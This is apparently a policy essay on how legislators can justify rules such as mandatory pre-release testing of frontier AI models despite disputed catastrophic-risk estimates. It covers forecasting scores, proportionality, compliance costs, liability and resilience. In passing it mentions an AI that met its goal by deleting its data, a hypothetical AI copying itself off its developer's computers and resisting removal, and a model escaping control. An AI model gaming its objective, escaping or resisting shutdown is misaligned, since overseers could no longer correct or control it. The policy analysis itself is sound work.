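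G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. Averaged over all events, she does worse than F by about 0.000025 on the log score and by about 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.3, and halving its effect on the average score takes four times as many forecasts. Shrinking that effect to the size of G's disadvantage would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score, both more than anyone will ever make.

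These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may get luckier questions. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If all the events had true chances below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough under the log score. G would expect ten of the thousand to happen, while F would expect about five. In principle, then, we could detect a habit of overstating the chances of rare events, though hardly from the records forecasters have now.

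Even a thousand questions about plane crashes and coups might not show who understands superintelligence, because skill at predicting such events may not carry over. This is the reference-class problem, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion more strongly than the trillion figure does.

They also point out that the log score gives an unsure forecaster a reason to stay towards the top of her range, because someone who gives an event no chance and then sees it happen suffers an infinite penalty. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures and that nobody is proposing restrictions because the risk is small. That may be a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but it is a lopsided way to find out how large the risk is.

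### Building an estimate from its parts

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that the experts' estimates have a basis. Extinction by AI has no precedent, but he thinks its components do. People would have to build an AI more capable than themselves, fail to align it with human interests, and die out as a result. Computers already beat humans at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting all of it. Humans and invasive species have driven less capable animals to extinction. Someone can estimate the probability of each step from cases like these and multiply the probabilities.

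The method works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an analyst gives an 80 per cent chance to superhuman AI, a 20 per cent chance that such an AI would be misaligned, and a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned one would kill everybody. The product is 1.6 per cent. A sceptic might choose 50, 5 and 2 per cent, which gives 0.05 per cent. A pessimist who chose 95, 50 and 50 per cent would get almost 24 per cent. None of these inputs is absurd, yet the pessimist's answer is 475 times the sceptic's. (All three sums also leave out other routes to disaster, such as terrorists with a capable model.)

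People can use Tokson's method to find where they disagree, even though it does not produce a figure that everyone must accept. In this example, the sceptic's and the pessimist's estimates of the probability that superhuman AI will arrive differ by less than a factor of two, but their estimates of the probability that a misaligned one would kill everyone differ by a factor of 25. A legislator could therefore use her next hearing to examine whether a misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone.

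Forecasts can be useful in the same way even when nobody trusts them as measurements. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. The legislator asks each how likely it is that, within two years, an AI will copy itself out of its developer's computers and resist removal. If the worried adviser says 60 per cent and the other says 1 per cent, she will learn something about both of them over the next two years. She could not do this with words like "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast, though without a number.

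Incidents can shift the estimates, though each bears on only some of the steps. The AI that deleted its data is evidence that goals go wrong, but almost no evidence about whether people would die out. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model in 2026, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. The decision is better evidence of what Anthropic believed, although the company had a commercial reason to release the model and presumably needed a stronger reason to hold it back. Incidents can also lower the long-run risk. Some of the same forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

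*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or higher. That is at best a bare majority, so Tokson's claim that a majority of AI experts hold this view is too strong. His argument hardly depends on a majority, though. If two engineers in five thought a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, the city would not keep it open just because the other three disagreed.

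Comparing AI experts to bridge engineers makes the AI experts' judgments seem better grounded than they are, because engineers have seen bridges collapse, whereas AI experts have no comparable catastrophe to learn from. This doesn't undermine Tokson's main point that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and genetic modification. For such dangers he favours maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but maximin creates its own problems when regulators weigh a measure's benefits against its burdens.

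### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state cannot legitimately use estimates of extinction risk to restrict AI development. They hold that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they think reasonable people can reject any such estimate.

This is a version of public justification, the requirement that coercion rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rawls, its best-known defender, thought that free people who reason in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and how to live. A state that closed shops on Sunday because God commands it would impose a creed on citizens who reasonably reject it, which would be wrong even if the creed were true. Rawls was also wary of disputed factual theories. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential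 Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, quote him excluding "elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium" along with religious doctrines. A theory about how a superintelligent machine would behave looks at least as disputable as an economic one.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus gave objectors more power than Rawls did. He held that a law is justified only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no law on the matter. Their reasons can differ, so one citizen may support a testing law to prevent epidemics and another to maintain trust in the industry. But the law is unjustified if even one reasonable developer has good grounds to think it worse than no law. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion might well think that about a law requiring a $20 million test.

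Tokson objects that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate much existing law and prevent most new regulation. He has a point. Economists disagree in good faith about minimum wages, and doctors disagree about how much evidence a new drug needs. If reasonable disagreement about a prediction were enough to defeat a law, governments could not regulate wages or drugs.

A defender could limit the principle to disagreements about values. It would then allow minimum wages and drug approval, but it would also allow AI rules, because the dispute over extinction is mostly about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest a better answer when they write that it is less critical for a forecast to satisfy every reasonable person in the case of "lower-stakes policy interventions". The justification required then rises with the burden, and the principle becomes part of proportionality instead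 of a veto that applies before any weighing.

Laws differ in what they assume about the risk. To justify stopping all frontier development, a government would probably have to claim that the risk is high, which many reasonable people reject. A duty to test can rest on the weaker claim that the chance of disaster is not known to be negligible. Someone can reasonably believe that the chance is negligible, but it is harder to argue reasonably that everybody should be sure of it when the median expert on a large panel gives a catastrophe at least a 2 per cent chance and staff at AI companies are signing warnings. The weaker claim doesn't justify rules against every imagined danger, because some, such as an alien invasion, don't have comparable expert concern behind them.

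### Those who would reject inaction

If reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is dangerous, they can also reject the belief that it is safe. A nurse who has read the same forecasts as the developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. When the developer releases an untested model, he exposes her to that risk because of a belief she reasonably rejects. She could ask why his doubts about the danger should be enough to block the law when her doubts about safety are not enough to block the release.

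Many people would take the nurse's side. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view, and that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping frontier development. These figures show that her concern is common, but polls cannot show that a belief is reasonable, and few of the respondents had a specific rule and its burdens in mind.

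A follower of Gaus would answer that the two cases differ. The state coerces the developer by threatening him with a fine. If there is no law, the state does nothing to the nurse, and doing nothing needs no justification. The presumption of liberty supports this answer.

But even when the state doesn't regulate the release, it uses force to protect the developer's decision. If the nurse broke into the data centre to stop the release, the police would arrest her. And if people have a right that others not impose risks on them, as McCarthy argues, the developer owes her a justification whatever the state does. The presumption of liberty means that the state must justify a rule first, but it doesn't make the developer's guess about the risk more authoritative than the nurse's. Once the state has offered a serious reason for a modest burden, the developer's disagreement alone does not defeat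 that reason.

Rawls's own theory partly supports the nurse. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. Porter and Gibbons argue that these people would be "greatly concerned" to reduce existential risk. Each generation would want earlier ones to have done what they reasonably could to keep humanity alive, and people must be alive to use their rights and liberties. Liberals who dislike adding up the welfare of trillions of future people can accept this argument because it does not depend on doing so.

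The argument helps her less than it seems to, because Rawls's choosers may rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. The risks from asteroids and nuclear war qualify, but Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI among the matters still up for debate. They count the risk of an engineered pandemic as uncontroversial, which suggests that a law against AI-assisted biological weapons would be easier to justify on Rawls's terms than one against a machine takeover. They conclude that Rawls's choosers have some reason not to insist on democracy, because voters and politicians neglect distant dangers. Their paper doesn't address how much a state may demand of a developer.

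### The marks of an extraordinary intervention

In 2026 the authors of the sceptical essay gave a more detailed account of the rules that worry them. In a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They name three features that make an intervention more extraordinary:

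- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative would work.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

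The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They place a rumoured order on voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale, and are much more worried about licences that would let officials decide which models people may share.

The hypothetical testing law has the first feature, since no model has yet caused such an epidemic, and the second, since the killer would be a stranger. It lacks the third because a legislature passed it. An executive order that forbade release without a licence would have all three.

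The features are a useful checklist, but some are better guides than others. Any rule against an unrecoverable disaster has to be precautionary, so being precautionary doesn't distinguish sensible rules from foolish ones. Who is directly responsible depends on the harm. If a company trains a model that escapes its control and attacks a power grid, the company is directly responsible, and there is no criminal for the law to pursue instead. Bypassing the legislature is a good reason to distrust a rule, however large the danger, but passing the rule as an ordinary bill removes that objection.

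Kapoor and Narayanan favour work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, and now argue less about whether anyone can quantify the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress does. They want existing institutions to survive but also to reform, and they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience. Their expectation about the speed of change goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that tested well but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

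Kapoor and Narayanan do not tell legislators that there is nothing to worry about. They call for evidence on whether AI will soon improve itself, which is the kind that mandatory evaluation could supply. They also admit that a criminal can use a tool before hospitals adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about biological weapons.

### What to write on the page

The legislator still lacks a probability for the harm. She should give a range and state its basis, how much confidence it deserves, and who disputes it.

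The range has to be about the harm that the rule addresses, which here is the chance that one untested model will cause a catastrophe, not the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2050. Suppose she takes the 2026 panel's median for rapid progress, 5 per cent by 2050, and expects developers to release about 500 frontier models by then. Spread evenly, the risk is one in ten thousand for each release. With the panel's 1 per cent for slow progress, it is one in fifty thousand. These figures are rough, because the risk will vary between releases and the panel was forecasting a disaster a hundred times deadlier than the one in the invented example, with biological weapons as only one possible cause. They still show that the risk from each release can be small even when the total risk by 2050 is alarming.

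She should give the medians of several groups, with the assumptions behind them, and mention serious people whose estimates fall outside that range. This is more useful than recording only the lowest and highest figures anyone has offered, which for AI would give a range from about zero to 99.9 per cent and rule out nothing. She should also say whether each figure is a mean or a median. In the 2023 survey the mean was three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

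Under "basis", she notes which parts of the estimate rest on past cases, which on modelling and which on judgement. For the biological weapon law, she might have experiments on how much an AI model helps a novice, some history of attempted attacks, and only opinion on how many people would attempt an attack.

The probability of a harm is different from how confident we can be in the estimate. Engineers might calculate a 1 per cent risk from thousands of failures, and a panel might guess the same figure, but the guess could be 0.01 or 10 per cent by next year. People can have more confidence in forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, because they can soon check them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected such forecasts from 339 experts, whose median answer was that AI would account for 7 per cent of American electricity use by 2030. Narayanan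 co-authored the paper, which is consistent with his view that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful even if forecasts of extinction are not.

Finally, she names the people who dispute the figure and gives their reasons. For the 2026 panel's numbers, she would write that Hubinger thinks the danger is greater and nearer, and that Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such numbers have any sound basis. She might add who employs each critic. If the tests later find that models give novices no real help with biological weapons, her successor can see which of these people expected that, and can lower the estimate or repeal the law.

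## Checking that the rule works, what it costs and whether a milder one would do

The legislator has named a harm and written down a range for its probability. Her law would remove only part of that risk, and she has to find out how much before she can judge whether the law is worth its cost.

### From the rule to fewer deaths

The invented law lets the developer release its model whatever the tests find, so it prevents a disaster only if four conditions are met. The law must cover the developer whose model would have helped the attacker. The tests must reveal the danger. Somebody must act on the result, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding the model back. And the attacker must be unable to get the same help from another model. Suppose the legislator puts the chance of meeting the first condition at 80 per cent, and each later one at 50 per cent if the earlier ones have been met. The law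 then prevents one disaster in ten, and the risk from each release falls from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000.

The law passes the suitability test if it reduces the danger at all, but she may later count only this tenth of the danger in its favour. If any of the four chances is zero, the law does not reduce the danger.

The first way a law can fail to cover the right developers is by setting the wrong threshold. Most of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an early version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. A revenue threshold misses a start-up that trains an enormous model before it has any customers. A spending threshold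 misses developers who get the same result more cheaply, and their number will grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too.

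Rules can also miss foreign developers. AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign*, an industry effort against the New York bill, objects that these developers could keep selling in the United States without disclosing anything. A legislature can partly close this gap by basing the rule on where a model is sold instead of where it is developed, but that does little about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

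A test may also fail to change any decision because it uses too little computing to find the danger. Long tasks need more computing than short ones, so a fixed computing budget cuts the model off on the tasks that would show what it can do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that such a budget can lead testers to underestimate a model's abilities. A developer who gets a falsely reassuring result may be less careful than one who ran no test.

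A test can also be useless because it comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. Whether they are right depends on which harm the legislator specified. A model can escape its developer's control before release, but a terrorist usually has to wait for the release unless he steals the model.

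Companies also have reasons to comply in name only. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. High costs give companies a reason to escape the EU AI Act's requirements, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue encourage them to keep to its letter. Under the invented law, a developer might hire the least thorough tester it could find. In R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), a group of trade associations argued that developers busy with checklists may protect consumers less. That could well happen while safety staff are scarce, but it is a stronger reason to make the required tests useful than to drop them.

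Finally, the activity may move elsewhere. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that overregulated firms can shift work to other jurisdictions. Encode, a group that campaigned for the RAISE Act, replies that companies stay in New York for its market and skilled workers, and that opponents of three earlier bills predicted an exodus that never came. For catastrophic misuse, the companies' location matters less than whether an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, holding back one dangerous model gives months of safety, and the 50 per cent the legislator gave the last step is too high for any longer period.

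### What testing costs

The easiest costs to count are staff, computing and outside testers, but even for these the available figures measure very different things. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is old but still has the most detailed calculation for general-purpose models. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, compared official estimates with answers from chatbots, and AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applied his method to the RAISE Act. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports actual spending on tests, while *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a rough judgement of what good tests would cost. For the EU's "high-risk" systems, such as software that judges whether someone should get a loan, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working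 Document* (2025) gives official estimates and *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* gives a German one.

| What the figure covers | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork for one general-purpose model, under a strict 2023 draft of the EU AI Act | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million | The Future Society, from salaries, interviews and costs in other industries |
| First year under the RAISE Act, per company | 1,070 to 2,810 hours | AEI, from language models |
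| Reporting under a proposed US federal rule, per company | 333 hours a year | Rinehart, from an official total of 5,000 hours |
| Running nine models on nine sets of tasks | About $40,000 | Hugging Face, from actual spending |
| Thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities | Perhaps millions of dollars a year | *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a judgement |
| One high-risk system in the EU | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | Germany's Federal Statistical Office, 2024 |
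| All providers of high-risk systems in the EU | At most €100 million to €500 million a year | European Commission, from its original impact assessment |

The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three to five months, an outside evaluation costing between €100,000 and €410,000, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total less than doubles between the smallest and the largest model considered, while the investment in the model grows more than thirtyfold, so compliance costs fall from 1.34 per cent of the investment to 0.07 per cent. These percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse for its next model. Outside testing may also have become more expensive. To test whether a model can exploit an unpublished software flaw, a tester may have to buy such a flaw, and Axios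 reports prices of $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Estimates in hours are less precise than they look. For the proposed federal rule, Rinehart got first-year figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours from three chatbots. He calls such estimates "heroic" and offers them as a check on official figures, which have a poor record. When US government auditors reviewed 200 official figures in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Even so, the RAISE Act estimate is a useful rough ceiling. At $100 an hour, about what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, 2,810 hours come to $281,000. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the $100 million that a developer had to spend on training before the early version applied to it.

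The European Commission admits that evidence on the AI Act's costs is limited. To find out how much more companies would pay if technical standards were late, it surveyed firms that had pledged to comply early, and received 44 responses. It calculated an average increase of 34 per cent and used this to justify postponing some of the rules. But two in five respondents to that question gave no figure, and the average appears to count them as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57 per cent. The Commission also estimated that its package of changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Of that, €223 million comes from dropping a duty to train staff about AI, on the assumption that the duty costs each company up to €1,000.

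Another widely circulated estimate is that complying with the AI Act could add up to 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* both repeat it. The percentage dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. If both figures described the same system, that system would cost about €2.4 million. €400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of a €500 million model.

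The $20 million in the invented law is much higher than any of these figures for a single model, so using it favours the law's opponents. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of frontier training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The test would add 4 per cent to the cost of a $500 million programme and 1 per cent to that of a $2 billion one.

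### Delay, lost benefits and lost freedom

Waiting three months may cost far more than the tests do. If the model would earn $2 billion a year, the delay postpones $500 million of sales, which is 25 times the testing bill. The developer will recover some of this from customers who use an older model and buy the new one later. But frontier models go out of date quickly, and a developer whose rivals face no delay may never make up the lost time. Testing during training would shorten the wait.

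Customers also lose when a rule delays a useful model. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives in its first year, a three-month delay could lead to 250 deaths, which the legislator has to compare with the deaths that the law may prevent. The figure would be lower if hospitals adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

Some products never appear at all, and nobody complains about a medicine or an app that they have never heard of. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper on the EU's data protection law, which found that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and reduced the benefit that consumers got from the app market by about a third. (Some of those apps may have been the ones the law was meant to stop.)

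*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also argues that AI will soon do much of the compliance work, including running tests and drafting reports. Legislators could write a rule that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would lower staff costs but would not shorten a fixed waiting period.

Rules can hold back research without forbidding it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software that later became the basis of online banking. A duty to test is much milder than a criminal investigation, but it would still stop a laboratory that cannot afford the tests from publishing its model. An early version of the RAISE Act avoided this problem by exempting academic institutions doing research.

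### Costs relative to the developer, and costs of its own making

Society gives up the same $20 million of skilled work whoever pays, so the legislator should count the full sum when she compares the law's costs with its benefits. To judge whether the burden is fair to a particular developer, she should look at the developer's size, since a sum that a large company can absorb may amount to a ban for a university laboratory.

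Thresholds are the usual remedy, so where to set them is fiercely disputed. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training with ten times as many operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. At that rate, a model at the proposed threshold would have cost about $10 million, and a $20 million test would triple the total. But complaints on behalf of small firms are sometimes about large ones. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the New York bill, points out that the "smaller" companies the bill covered were a handful of large ones, for which the cost was a tiny fraction of the total.

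A burden also counts for less if the developer brought it on itself. Suppose one company tests its model throughout training and finishes a week after training ends, while its rival does nothing until the launch date and then has to wait three months. The rival cannot fairly blame the law for the whole delay. Its customers did not choose to start the tests late, though, so what they lose by waiting still counts in full. A company also cannot count the burden of tests it would have run anyway. But a developer is not always at fault for a choice that adds to its burden. One that lets anyone download its model can no longer monitor users and may therefore need stricter tests, but it also gives researchers something they value.

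### Promises and disclosure

The testing law fails on necessity only if a milder measure would prevent about as many deaths. The mildest option is a promise, such as the voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) largely welcomes that commitment as a path towards self-regulation. Such a promise may work as well as a law for a company that keeps it. But a law requiring the same tests would add almost nothing to that company's costs, and the legislator is worried about companies that would break the promise or never make it.

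Compulsory disclosure is more demanding, and several states have chosen it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They defend California's SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which the state can use to write better laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits several requirements of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

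Disclosure works as well as a testing duty if developers already test properly. Otherwise it is weaker, because a developer that has never looked for biological dangers has nothing alarming to publish and may prefer not to look. Publicity also works mainly because customers can switch to a competitor, but most of the people an epidemic would kill are not customers. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

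The legislator could still start with disclosure and add a testing duty later. If developers release about 20 frontier models a year, and the tests would prevent one disaster per 100,000 releases, waiting a year adds about a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster. The delay might be reasonable if a year of disclosure would show whether the tests work, but it would be hard to defend if she expected to learn nothing from it.

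### Making developers pay afterwards

Under liability, a company pays for harm after it happens and decides how to avoid causing any. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this suits a danger experts disagree about. Regulators who write safety rules or approve models must judge the risk in advance, while a court can wait for an actual injury. A company that believes its model is harmless can release it and pays nothing if that belief is right. Companies also know more than regulators about their own models, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge even where no rule requires it.

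Much depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether he should have bought a lighter car or stayed at home. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the model. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it has a reason to consider whether it should build the model at all.

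Liability falls short for very large harms because victims cannot collect more than the company has. If a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that causes $10 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5 per cent of that harm. Harm on this scale is plausible. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

This weakens the developer's reasons for taking care long before any disaster. At a probability of one in ten thousand, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million. The $20 million test removes a tenth of the risk, so it prevents $100 million of expected harm but saves the developer just $5 million. A developer that thinks only about its liability will not buy the test. It would make the same choice if the possible harm were $100 trillion,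 because bankruptcy would still limit what it could pay. Real executives also care about their reputations and their lives, so they would presumably take somewhat more care.

Weil proposes a solution to this problem in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the jury would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger risk that the developer took. The payment depends on how often such near misses occur. In the example, the developer would otherwise escape paying for almost all of the $1 billion of expected harm. If one release in a hundred leads to a near miss, the payment for each near miss has to be about $100 billion, which the developer could survive. If only one release in a thousand does, the payment rises to $1 trillion, which is twice what the developer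 is worth and so again more than it can pay.

American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's loss. Jurors would have to estimate the risk after hearing rival experts, so courts would face the same disagreement that liability seemed to avoid. Weil replies that jurors can make mistakes in individual cases as long as their estimates aren't systematically too high or too low. But when experts differ by a factor of a hundred, nobody can tell whether jurors' estimates are too high or too low.

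Friedman proposes that if one frontier company caused more damage than it could pay for, its rivals would cover the excess. They would pay in proportion to how risky they were, judged by a formula that might use their computing power and AI revenue. American banks already pay for deposit insurance under a formula of this type. Companies would have a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools. With five companies worth $500 billion each, victims could collect up to $2.5 trillion, or 25 per cent of the harm instead of 5, provided that the catastrophe did not also destroy the value of the other four. Friedman accepts that the scheme cannot eliminate catastrophic risk by itself. It is also probably no milder than a test, because a careful company could lose everything through a rival's recklessness, which is far harder to justify to that company than a $20 million evaluation.

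The state could instead require developers to carry insurance. Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. In a $10 trillion disaster, it would pay a tenth of one per cent. Insurance would help most when the developer is a start-up with no money, and would add little if the developer could already pay $500 billion. An insurer might inspect the model and charge less for a safer one. But if the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand, the fair premium for $10 billion of cover is only $1 million, so a discount would not persuade anyone to spend $20 million on tests. Compulsory insurance may not be a mild rule, because a developer could not release a model that no insurer would cover, and private companies would in effect have the power to refuse a licence.

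Liability and insurance therefore work best for harms that a company can pay for. They cannot replace tests for the catastrophe the legislator wants to prevent, though she can use both. Weil asks only that safety statutes say expressly that they preserve people's right to sue.

### Preparing society instead

Resilience is the strongest alternative to the testing law because it could prevent some of the same deaths without compelling the developer to do anything. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who has learned how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. Unlike a testing law, which helps only with the models it covers, these measures work whichever model the attacker used, and even if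 he used none.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from computer security. Programs for finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and they work far faster than people can. Defenders used the same programs, often with better access to the systems they were protecting, and governments did not have to restrict them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of the internet were painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites. They also think that defences which depend on restricting models are brittle.

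The precedent is less reassuring for epidemics. A company can restore its website within days of a cyberattack, and its engineers can send out a software fix overnight, but deaths that occur while a vaccine is being developed are irreversible.

Resilience also involves more coercion than it appears to. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody else has to bear them. If the state orders DNA suppliers to screen their customers, it compels companies that did not build the model, and if it pays for the screening itself, it compels taxpayers. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restricting AI developers is that they are not directly responsible for an attack, but DNA suppliers seem no more directly responsible. The legislator has to count the burden of resilience, even though it may still be smaller than the burden of restricting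 developers.

She also has to ask whether anyone will put the defences in place, because defences that have only been proposed don't make her law unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that the US government has been slow to act on resilience, which requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies.

She can, however, have both resilience and a testing duty. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. She therefore has to ask what the duty would add to resilience.

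Suppose better screening and faster vaccines removed 80 per cent of the risk from each release, leaving 2 in 100,000. Tests that prevent a tenth of the remaining disasters would then reduce the risk by only 1 in 500,000, a fifth of what they achieved before, for the same $20 million. On these figures, every improvement in resilience weakens the case for the law. The tests would achieve more if the results reached people who can use them. If DNA suppliers and health agencies learn that a model can help a novice obtain a particular pathogen, the suppliers know which orders to examine and the agencies know which vaccine to prepare. The law would then protect people even if the developer releases the model anyway or the attacker uses a different one. As drafted, it requires the developer only to run the tests. The legislator could make it considerably more effective, at almost no extra cost,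 by also requiring the developer to report the results to the agencies responsible for those defences.

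## Weighing the burden against the risk

Once a legislator knows how much a law would reduce the risk and what burden it would impose, she needs a rule for deciding whether the reduction justifies the burden. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed several, and two people who apply different rules can disagree about whether to require a licence even when they agree on all the facts.

The earlier example followed one developer through one release. A law covers a whole industry for years, so comparing the rules takes a new set of invented figures. Suppose a frontier model could cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. At the US regulators' figure of $10 million a life, the harm comes to $10 trillion. The legislator is considering two laws:

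- A duty to evaluate costs $50 million a year and cuts the risk by a tenth. The money would pay for 20 tests at $2.5 million each, which is closer to the published estimates than the earlier $20 million.
- A licence, which includes the same evaluation, costs $5 billion a year, mostly through delay and lost benefits. It cuts the risk by three tenths.

She puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year if she does nothing, which adds up to about 2.4 per cent by 2050. That is between the 2026 expert panel's medians for slow and rapid AI progress, though the panel was estimating the chance of a far deadlier disaster.

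### Expected cost and benefit

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of that precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A legislator can do the same, except that her law removes only part of the risk. She adopts it if

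probability × harm × share of the risk removed > cost.

The break-even probability is the one at which the two sides are equal.

| Choice | Cost a year | Risk removed | Expected benefit at 1 in 1,000 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation instead of no rule | $50 million | 10% | $1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Licence instead of no rule | $5 billion | 30% | $3 billion | About 1 in 600 |
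| Licence instead of evaluation | $4.95 billion | A further 20% | $2 billion | About 1 in 400 |

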